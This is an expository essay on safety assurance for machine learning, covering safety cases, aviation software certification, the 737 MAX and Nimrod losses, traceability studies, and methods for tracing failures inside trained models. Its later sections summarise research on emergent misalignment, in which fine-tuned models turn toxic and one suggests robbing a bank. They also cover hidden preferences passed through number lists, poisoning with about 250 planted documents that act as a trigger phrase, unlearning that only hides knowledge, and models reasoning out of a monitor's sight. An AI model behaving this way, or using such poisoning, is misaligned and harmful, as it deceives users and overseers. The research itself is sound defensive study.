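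This doesn't work for every scenario. Climbing away has its own risks, and if glare triggers it on one landing in 500, someone needs rates to compare those risks with the ones it prevents. Under AMLAS, the system's safety requirements should state what level of risk is acceptable, and ISO 21448 includes an estimate of the remaining risk. The objection is a good argument against using STPA alone to approve an aircraft, but not much of one against using it to decide what to measure. Without that step, a company may calculate a very precise miss rate and never examine what the autopilot does after a miss.

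### Evidence that could have gone the other way

The second objection is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits a belief and overlooking the rest. The people who write them work for the company that wants approval, and their job is to start from the claim that the system is safe and find evidence for it. A British inquiry made much the same criticism of the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

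One safeguard is to ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose the claim is that the detector reliably finds wet runways in low sun, but it actually misses one in five. It would still find all the runways in a test of three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so that result is weak evidence for the claim. In a test of 50 different runways, its chance of finding them all would be about one in 70,000. A safety case could report either result with the same sentence, "the detector found every wet runway in low sun".

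Developers can also record counter-arguments next to each claim. A critic of the fragment above could object that an average may hide a condition in which the detector often fails. The team breaks down its results and finds that 100 of the 15,000 test images show a wet runway with the sun low and straight ahead, and that the detector missed 20 of those. The claim about 98 of 100 images is still true but no longer enough. The company has to exclude these conditions from the operating domain or show that the autopilot climbs away safely. It then records in the safety case the objection, who raised it, and why the company considers it settled, so that later readers can disagree.

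Kroll and colleagues cite Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety cases, who recommend this kind of scepticism throughout the process to counter complacency and confirmation bias. But Kroll and colleagues also report that, in experiments, designated devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent wasn't sincere or when colleagues saw it as a formality. A safety case that raises and answers many minor objections could still be as biased as one that raises none. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision.

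Independent review addresses the incentive more directly. Lee and colleagues assign it to a validator, either a government body or an accredited outside company, which checks that a safety case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic. The validator can catch a missing argument or a doubtful test, but will find it harder to notice a scenario that nobody wrote down. A reviewer who sees only the developer's documents is likely to overlook much of what the developer overlooked.

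AMLAS introduces independence earlier, when people collect the evidence. The verification team looks for realistic ways for the model to fail, and it hides its images from the developers so that they can't train the model to pass its tests. Hawkins and colleagues want more separation for more critical systems, up to a different team or organisation. They also advise looking for combinations of difficult conditions, which are rare in ordinary data. For the runway detector, such a team might have flown approaches into a low sun after rain before any airline did.

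## Whether staged safety records make systems safer

A hidden test set, a data log and a safety case all take time and money, even for a simulated brake like SMIRK. Engineers who defend this expense usually point to aviation, which has both careful records and very safe software, but it is much less clear that the records made the software safe.

### A claim that had to change its wording

Daniels (2014) makes the usual claim in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*: more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had attributed a hull loss in passenger service to software failure. (A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or leaves it not worth repairing.) Rushby (2011) says much the same about crashes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*.

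On 26 October 2018, when there were over 25,000 jets, Daniels repeated the claim on a mailing list for safety engineers. Three days later a Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. Flight-control software had pushed the nose down on both planes. Daniels (2020) now says that no hull loss has come from software that implemented its requirements incorrectly, but that several fatal accidents have come from software that correctly implemented unsafe requirements. Levy and Perl, who want AI regulators to copy aviation, still write that there are no recorded commercial crashes attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, which is true only if "failure" means not meeting the requirements.

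The narrower claim is still impressive. Rushby reports that essentially all known flight-software failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors, which fits DO-178's purpose of ensuring that code meets its requirements. But this is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the standard for machine learning, because its best results are in the step from detailed requirements to code, which a trained model doesn't have.

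Counting only crashes also hides some errors. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005. An accelerometer had failed, and after a restart the software did not check whether it was still broken. The pilot got warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. The aircraft climbed 2,000 feet on its own before the pilot regained control and landed safely. The flight doesn't count against the safety record because the crew prevented a crash. Daniels worries that aviation has relied less on its automation than people suppose.

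### How much level A delivers

The National Research Council found a "pervasive lack of evidence" about which development methods and certification schemes work. It described claims of extraordinary dependability based on following a process as "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

In one of the few available comparisons of software certified to levels A and B, analysts found no discernible difference in the errors that remained, many of which were serious. This is weak evidence against the standard, DO-178B, because by Rushby's count it sets 66 objectives for level A and 65 for level B. The comparison therefore mainly tests the one extra objective, the strictest form of test coverage, and can't show whether the 65 shared objectives help. Level D has only 28 objectives, so comparing A with D would reveal more. Daniels proposes a similar experiment. One team would verify an open-source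 program to level D, another would take the same program to level C and then on to B and A, and researchers would count the defects found at each level for the effort spent.

Rushby tries to estimate what level A achieves with a short formula:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

"Perfect" software would never cause a safety failure, however long people used it. Aviation takes no credit for the second factor and in effect sets it to 1. To reach a failure rate of one in a billion, the first factor must then be one in a billion too, and Rushby doubts that it is. The software in the known incidents had flown far less than a billion hours, so the real failure rate may be nearer one in 10 million hours, or worse. Makers also test whole aircraft very heavily, which could plausibly bring the second factor down to one in 1,000. That leaves:

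10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

On this estimate, about one level A program in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw. The calculation is rough, and Rushby acknowledges that it simplifies, for example by treating failures per hour and failures per use as the same. One in 10,000 would still be a very good result for reviews and documents, but it falls far short of one in a billion.

For the runway detector, the first factor is 1, because the detector is known to miss some runways and no record of its training can make it perfect. All the assurance therefore has to come from the second factor, which means testing. Nuclear regulators already treat reactor protection software this way. They assume it is imperfect and typically want tests to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The data records are still necessary, but mainly as evidence that the tests were fair.

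The detector's runtime monitor is a better candidate for perfection, since it consists of a few hundred lines of ordinary code. It also offers a way around the problem of shared failures. Rushby points out that engineers can multiply the detector's failure rate by the chance that the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor catches every dangerous error, whichever landings defeat the detector. If the detector is dangerously wrong on one landing in 1,000, and reviewers put the chance of a flaw in the monitor at one in 100, the combined risk is at most:

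1/1,000 × 1/100 = one in 100,000 landings

The one-in-100 figure is a judgement, and it has to cover the monitor's requirements as well as its code. If a 30-pixel error can cause an accident, a monitor with a 40-pixel limit isn't perfect in this sense. Even so, a company with a limited budget for DO-178-style records would probably improve safety more by spending it on the monitor than on the network.

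### Experiments with and without links

There is better evidence that traceability helps people change software. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing programs, a project planner and a health-records system, and provided traceability links for half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on programming skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions, which would mean, for example, 60 correct solutions instead of 40.

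Maintenance is a good activity to test because it introduces many dangerous errors. The National Research Council cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of the recalls, and in 192 of those cases, changes made after the software's release had introduced the defect.

But the experiment doesn't measure safety. Its tasks also had a place in the code where the solution belonged, and a detector that fails in glare may not have one. The 50% figure may therefore not apply to safety or to machine learning systems.

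In *Preventing Defects*, Rempel and Mäder (2017) compared defect rates with the completeness of traceability links in 24 open-source projects, for four activities that depend on such links. For three of the four, more complete links went with a lower defect rate. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that the links improve the product, but it is a correlation. A careful team is likely to keep good links and also write good code, and the study can't fully separate the effect of the links from the effect of the team's care.

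In industry the links are often poor. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, describes traceability in practice as mostly ad hoc, with links that decay as the software changes. Researchers who examined documents that companies had submitted to the FDA for approval of medical devices found serious deficiencies, such as missing or redundant links, in almost all of them. Every company had tried to follow the FDA's guidance and knew that a regulator would read the documents, so regulators who write a new rule for machine learning shouldn't expect accurate links merely because they require them.

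Rempel also describes how certification can harm safety, a problem known as the Big Freeze. Once a product is certified, renewing the evidence is so expensive that companies avoid changing the product. If retraining the runway detector means repeating months of paperwork every time, a company may put up with a known weakness in glare for longer than it should.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX new engines and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had set it off on each of the two flights that crashed. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) gives the death tolls as 189 and 157.

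The MCAS software apparently met its requirements. Daniels (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, finds no evidence to the contrary and thinks the engineers considered only a single activation. In fact, MCAS could activate repeatedly until the stabiliser was fully nose-down. The FAA (2022) lists these repeated commands among the safety issues, along with the reliance on one sensor and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. MSDN Magazine reports that the documents sent to the FAA put this movement at 0.6 degrees, while MCAS could command 2.5 degrees each time. Two activations would therefore move the stabiliser more than eight times as far as the documents described.

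JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA that the FAA asked to review the certification. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The hazard assessments did not consistently reflect these changes. The documents were extensive but fragmented, and none of those sent to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the function. The hazard assessment also stated the assumption that pilots would immediately counter heavy control forces by re-trimming the aircraft, but the crews on the accident flights didn't behave that way.

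Critics of staged records can fairly cite this case, since Boeing produced extensive documentation and two aircraft still crashed. The panel warned that complying with every applicable regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". But better traceability might have helped. If someone had linked the 0.6-degree figure to each analysis that relied on it, engineers should have revisited all of those analyses when the figure changed to 2.5. That would have given several people a reason to check the number again, though it wouldn't have guaranteed a safe requirement.

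Something similar could easily happen to the runway detector. A company could retrain it for a new airline, and the longest run of missed images could grow from 10 to 30 while the autopilot's hazard analysis still listed 10.

### The Nimrod's safety case

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft shows that a safety case may be worth little when its writers already believe the aircraft is safe. The Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Rushby summarises its verdict on the aircraft's safety case as "worthless".

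The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the safety case shortly before the accident. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over the safety case, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% had no classification. The independent adviser who was supposed to catch such gaps missed them.

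Haddon-Cave's review says that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss. Hot pipes ran close to places where fuel could collect, and someone looking for possible causes of a fire could have discovered this by inspecting the aircraft.

### Five explanations for one record

Several things besides documents could explain aviation's safety record, and they nearly always occur together. In *A small taste of what we're up against*, a reply to Daniels's post of October 2018, Martyn (2018) pointed out that aircraft are built to survive the failure of individual components and that avionics companies have strong economic reasons to go well beyond the standards. Rushby adds that a few experienced companies do most of the work, and that new generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years, which leaves time to learn from the previous generation.

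| Possible cause | What it does in aviation | Would a documentation rule for machine learning bring it along? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Link requirements to code and tests | Partly: it can cover data, tests and ordinary code, but not individual weights |
| Independent review | People outside the design team challenge the evidence | Only if reviewers also get access, time and the power to refuse |
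| Conservative design | Engineers reuse what has worked and change it slowly | No |
| Redundancy and trained crews | An error in one part rarely destroys the aircraft | No: this takes a rule about the design |
| Learning from accidents | Investigators publish causes, and later standards reflect them | Partly: the records would help, but someone has to investigate and publish |

The 737 MAX roughly shows what documents achieve when other items in the table are weak. Its MCAS software relied on one sensor. The FAA had delegated most of the approvals to Boeing staff, some of whom reportedly came under undue pressure, and the FAA's own engineers knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The 777 near Perth is roughly the reverse case, since its certified software contained an error and the crew prevented an accident. Two cases can't settle how much each cause contributes, but they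 suggest that review and redundancy contribute a lot.

The National Research Council attributes aviation's safety record largely to a culture of meticulous attention to detail and strong aversion to risk. It adds that much of the benefit of DO-178B may come from the culture its strict demands create. If so, the documents help even when nobody reads them, because writing them makes engineers careful. That would be the most hopeful argument for requiring documentation in machine learning, where few companies have such a culture yet.

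Experience in computer security is evidence against the idea that staged safety records make systems safer. Software companies seeking evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, typically hire a contractor to write the required documents, which a separate team of evaluators reads. Microsoft put Windows 2000 through this process, which cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. The product still had many vulnerabilities that attackers could use. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft's developers thought through possible attacks during development and ran tools that search code for errors. Before any Common Criteria evaluation, Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000. The comparison comes from Microsoft, and the two systems differed in other ways, but the National Research Council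 also found no evidence that evaluated products in general had fewer vulnerabilities.

The contractor's documents could hardly have made Microsoft's developers more careful, since somebody else wrote them, often after the developers had finished. So a rule for machine learning should probably specify who writes the records and when. A labelling team that logs each disagreement as it happens may notice that its instructions for marking runway thresholds are ambiguous, which a consultant writing the data section a month before the audit would miss.

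### What AI developers write down

Most AI developers work under no such rule. They usually document a model with a model card, a short description of its training, intended uses and limits. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About three-quarters described the training, but only about 17% had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation, the sections a safety engineer would look at first.

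Large companies publish more, but the amount varies from year to year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large models out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release. To explain why the runway detector missed a runway at dusk, engineers would need records of its training data and its use after release.

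Some evidence suggests that documentation changes behaviour, but not that it prevents harm. When researchers asked companies to report on themselves for the 2024 index, each company disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 questions on average. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and weekly downloads then rose moderately. The cards may have helped people choose well, or they may only have made the models look more trustworthy.

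Researchers could directly test safety records for machine learning at fairly low cost. They could take a set of runway images, shift the labels on 2,000 of them, remove nearly all the images of wet runways in low sun, and train a detector on the result. They could then give the detector and its data to 40 engineers, give half of them the full lineage records as well, and count how many in each group find both faults within a week.

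## Whether a failure can be traced inside a trained model

An engineer in that experiment could find both faults in the data and still not know whether either one made the detector miss a particular runway. JetBlue's mechanics could replace the suspect computer and test the system again, but nobody can remove 2,000 mislabelled photographs from the weights of a trained model.

Tracing a failure inside a trained model means finding something without which the failure would not have happened, such as a group of training images, a stage of training or a mechanism among the neurons. The investigator then has to confirm the finding by changing only that one thing and checking whether the failure disappears.

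The definition can miss causes when any one of several would have been enough to produce the failure. Suppose two contractors both marked the wrong runway threshold, and either batch of labels was enough to make the detector fail. Removing just one batch doesn't prevent the failure, so testing the batches separately identifies neither as a cause. Training data contain a lot of repetition, so investigators have to test possible causes in groups as well as individually.

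### Training again without the suspect data

The most direct test resembles the earlier comparison of ten models with ten, but investigators remove the suspect images instead of adding new ones. They train ten detectors on all the data, ten without the suspect images, and ten without an equally large random selection, because less data can itself cause errors. Then they compare the groups' average miss rates on, say, 200 new photographs of wet runways in low sun.

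If the miss rate typically varies by 3 percentage points between runs with different starting weights (the standard deviation), the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of:

√(3²/10 + 3²/10) ≈ 1.3 points

Investigators should distrust a difference of less than about 2.6 points. If they trained only one detector of each kind, chance alone would often make the two differ by 4 points.

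The test also provides more information about detectors like the one that failed than about that detector itself. Suppose seven of the ten detectors trained on all the data miss the runway in the photograph from the aircraft, but only one of the ten trained without the suspect images does. The suspect images made a miss more likely. But the other three detectors trained on all the data found the runway, so the data alone didn't determine whether a detector would miss it.

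Testing 100,000 images one at a time would take 100,000 retrainings, and more if any were repeated. Data lineage lets investigators group the images by flight, camera and contractor. If one of 1,000 such batches caused the failure, they can find it in about ten rounds by removing half the batches, retraining to see which half matters, and halving again. The early rounds are hard to interpret because a detector trained on half the data is worse at everything. Copies of the weights saved during training narrow the search further. If the misses begin between the sixth copy and the seventh, the team can go back to the sixth and continue training with different data.

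Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small language models after removing selected text from their training data. One test concerned words like "anymore", which normally need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore" is fine, but "I'm playing anymore" isn't. A model trained on 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) picked the correct sentence in 86% of pairs. After retraining without the sentences that showed this pattern, the score fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

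Facts were much harder to trace. The researchers took 3,221 facts that each linked two names, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and whose names occurred together at least ten times in Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia consistently got about 660 of them right. They then removed the sentences containing both names, along with those containing only one if that name was fairly rare, and trained a new model. It still got about 400 of the 660 right, presumably by piecing them together from other text. The sentences that stated those 400 facts weren't necessary, so by the definition above they weren't the cause.

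### Insecure code and bad behaviour

Retraining tests have had one famous success. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took finished language models and fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, on a small set of examples of code with security holes. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began giving toxic answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this didn't happen after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational.

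The educational version is a useful control because it suggests that the context in which the model learned to write insecure code mattered, as well as the code itself. Someone who searched the training data only for insecure code would have missed this.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they fine-tuned the company's GPT-4o model on 6,000 questions with either wrong or right answers. Only training on wrong answers produced broad misbehaviour. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained to give bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

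They also mixed good and bad examples. With health advice, mild misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the answers (1,500 of the 6,000) were subtly wrong. With code, it took 75%. None of the 1,500 wrong health answers was decisive on its own, so an investigator could not trace the bank robbery suggestion to any one of them and could properly blame only a large part of the data set.

This is still good tracing by the standards of machine learning. The researchers identified the stage of training and the kind of data responsible, and changing the data changed the behaviour. The work also took fairly little compute, because fine-tuning is short. Repeating the whole training of GPT-4o dozens of times to explain one bad answer would be impractical.

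### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate what would happen if someone removed a training example, without training again. For a training example z and a failed case z′, the formula is:

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the list of slopes ∂L/∂w for the training example, one for each weight, and ∇L(z′) is the same list for the failed case. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the average training loss change when the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far the weights would move without the example. Combining this estimate with ∇L(z′) gives the effect on the failed case. A negative score makes the example a possible cause of the failure, because it means that the loss on the failed case would fall if the example were removed. The estimated change in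 loss from removing one of n training examples is the score divided by n.

The one-weight model makes this concrete. With its trained weight of 0.518, it puts the corner in picture two 9.6 pixels too low, a loss of about 92. To estimate how much picture one is to blame, take the slopes at that weight, which are 5,760 for picture one and −5,760 for picture two. H is 250,000, so:

influence = −5,760 × 5,760 / 250,000 ≈ −133

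Dividing by two, the number of pictures, gives an estimated fall in loss of 66. If the model is retrained on picture two alone, the weight becomes 0.55, the error disappears and the loss falls by the full 92. The formula identified the right picture but underestimated the effect by more than a quarter, because it assumes a small change and removing half the data is a large one.

H has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a network with ten million weights it has 100 trillion entries and takes up about 400 terabytes. Researchers have to approximate it, and some methods leave it out. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in neural networks. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, even an exact calculation of the effect of removing one example can miss the joint effect of a group, and the result is sensitive to chance differences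 between training runs.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the two main ways researchers check influence estimates. One tests whether the scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The other tests whether the scores rank examples already known to support an answer at the top. The results are mixed, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting data.

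Sindlinger and colleagues applied the second kind of check to abilities that their retraining tests had already traced to particular sentences. For each query, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest scores. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten showed the right pattern. For "himself" and "herself", the best figure was 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found the right pattern every time. For facts, the best figure was 35% in one collection of texts and 26% in Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences were related in some way, for instance by mentioning Paris but not France.

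A ranking of this quality gives investigators a list of suspect examples, which they have to check by retraining. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, did this for emergent misalignment in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They mixed equal parts harmless and harmful examples, ranked them by several methods, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. This substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every setting. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% often led to worse behaviour than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, a score for "evil" answers rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

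Kowal and colleagues also show that influence functions can pick out irrelevant training examples. One model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing. Ordinary influence functions picked out training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. The researchers got more relevant examples by measuring influence on a pattern inside the model that represents evil behaviour, instead of on the exact words of the answer. For the runway detector, the equivalent mistake would be to blame images with the same trees in the background.

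Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 57 seconds with the simplest alternative, which only compares each example with the internal pattern. At those speeds, a million examples would take about 13 days with influence functions and 16 hours with the alternative. The 13-day estimate leaves out computing H⁻¹. But the faster method sometimes failed completely when the bad examples looked unlike the bad behaviour, as when mistakes in school mathematics made a model evil. An investigator would particularly want help with such cases.

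*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone acting in bad faith could pick the attribution method that supports a desired claim, despite negative results from other methods. A developer in a dispute over bad labels would have a motive to do this. Investigators could reduce the risk by choosing their methods, and the retraining test they will use to check the result, before anyone sees a ranking.

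### Switching off a mechanism

Instead of looking for the data responsible, investigators can look inside the finished model. Wang and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations, the numbers that a layer passes on, as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Each item, or feature, is a particular pattern across many neurons. They proceeded in four steps:

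1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and measured the activity of 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's pattern to the activations of the original model to see whether it misbehaved, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting these from the misaligned models made them behave better.
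4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represented.

The feature with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona", responded to quotes from morally questionable characters. Among the models examined, a rise in its activity distinguished every misaligned model from every normal one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the behaviour test still showed no misalignment, so it could be useful as an early warning.

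Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Villains are likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the model's imitation of villains, including their other behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and could raise the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% by strengthening one of them. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. Training a model without such stories would test whether the features depend on them.

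The toxic persona feature is only roughly equivalent to a broken wire. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting it almost completely suppressed the misbehaviour in the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but not in the one fine-tuned on bad legal information. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports that training on bad advice also weakened a feature linked to the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Restoring that feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, without directly changing the toxic persona feature.

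Two interventions on different features each largely corrected the same failure. The misbehaviour may require both a strong villain feature and a weak assistant feature, like two inputs to a fault tree that must occur together. Or either intervention may be strong enough to override whatever went wrong. Switching a feature off shows that it can control the behaviour, but not that the fault lies there. Similarly, cutting power to an aircraft's elevator motor would stop a pitch-down without revealing anything about the software.

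A similar test on the runway detector could start from the photograph it got wrong. Engineers edit out the glare, run the detector on both versions and record every neuron's output. They then copy outputs from the clean run into the run with glare, a few neurons at a time, until the detector places the corners correctly. Suppose this takes 40 neurons. If the same 40 also restore the corners in most other photographs with glare, the engineers have found a mechanism. If they work only for that photograph, the engineers have probably just found a way to force the right answer.

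Repairs inside a model need the same suspicion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, a detector could pass its glare test after a repair but still have the old weakness in slightly different light.

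### What data records can miss

A 2025 result shows a limit to what an investigator can learn by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, built on the same base model, acquired the preference after training on the numbers, although nothing in them referred to owls. An inspector who had only the lists would approve them, so lineage records have to include which model generated each piece of data and what that model had trained on.

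The other result came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This number was enough for models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Records that describe data by source and percentage would not show so few documents, so they need to cover individual documents. Spot checks would probably miss them too. If a company inspects 10,000 documents at random out of 100 million, there is about a 97.5% chance that it sees none of the 250.

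### Whether neurons are parts

The case against copying aviation's fault tracing rests partly on the premise that a trained model has no discrete components. For several years most researchers thought that single neurons, at least, were not such components. Anthropic (2023) judged the neuron "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron carries part of several unrelated ones. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to undo this mixing.

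Two papers from 2026 strongly challenge this view. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits, groups of connected units that carry out a task together, can be as small when traced through ordinary neurons as when traced through learned features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to find some of those examples, counted a neuron's strong positive and strong negative outputs separately. In one open language model, roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

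Cammarata's work on image models is more relevant to the runway detector. In an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but in a better-designed model of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% were. Smaller versions were also easy to interpret, but their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. A detector small enough for an aircraft's computer might therefore have an easily interpreted neuron for "long bright edge" that responds to both runways and glare.

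Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output, not just at what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found that changing a fact usually requires altering many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact.

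*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from Goodfire, gives the most relevant numbers for fault finding. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the parts of another open model that they studied, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons respond to unrelated things.

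The critics mostly dispute how broadly this applies. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the results hold for those laboratories' unpublished designs.

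Both sides could be right, since one measures how readable each neuron is and the other measures how many neurons take part. An investigator who has to follow 286,000 readable neurons for every word would have trouble finding the relevant ones, roughly as a programmer would in a very long program with no index. A particular failure may depend on far fewer neurons, as in the invented case of the 40 neurons, but the investigator would still have to identify them.

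The claim that trained models have no discrete components now looks too strong, because neurons seem to be units that researchers can describe, switch off and follow through a circuit. But neurons have no specified function. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in an open model that adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. No designer decided that one neuron should serve both. If the model wrongly answered "John" to another question, an engineer would have no specification to test the neuron against, and so couldn't declare it faulty.

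An engineer could write a specification after training, for example by describing a neuron in the detector as "responds to long bright edges" and testing whether it does. The neuron would still pass this test when it responds to glare, because the edge of a wet reflection is long and bright. A requirement would have to explain why the system needs a response to such edges, which ones count, and what should happen when the neuron responds to the wrong one. The engineer also could not replace the neuron on its own, because the rest of the network was trained to work with it as it was. After retraining, the neuron at the same position may do something else, so the engineer would have to describe it again, whereas a flight computer has the same function from one software version to the next.

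### How precise an investigation could be

The precision an investigator could expect today depends heavily on the cost of retraining. A detector that trains in a day allows the full comparison of 30 models, in a month on one machine or in a day on 30. For a large language model this is realistic only for fine-tuning. These are rough judgements, assuming full access to the model and good records:

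| Question | Runway detector | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Which version failed, and what did it train on? | Exact | Exact for fine-tuning; often patchy for the original web text |
| At what stage did the weakness appear? | To the nearest saved copy | To the nearest saved copy |
| What kind of data caused it? | Usually, by retraining | Often for fine-tuning; rarely for the original training |
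| Which single example caused it? | Rarely | Rarely |
| Which internal mechanism produced it? | Sometimes, as a group of neurons | Sometimes, for broad and repeatable behaviour |
| Which part failed to meet its requirement? | No such part in the network | No such part in the network |

A failure is much easier to trace if engineers can repeat it. Wang and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as a relatively straightforward case because they already knew about the behaviour, could easily trigger it, and had copies of the model from before and after a short fine-tuning. When an airline reports a single missed runway, engineers start with none of these advantages. They have to collect similar photographs until they can measure a miss rate, and if the miss never happens again, they can't tell whether an intervention has fixed it.

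Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can give investigators an easily obtained clue. After OpenAI trained one such model to write insecure code, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now gives priority to finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because real incidents have created a need for forensic work. The tools for that work are improving quickly, but investigators can use them only if somebody has kept or can recreate the model's weights, inputs and internal activations.

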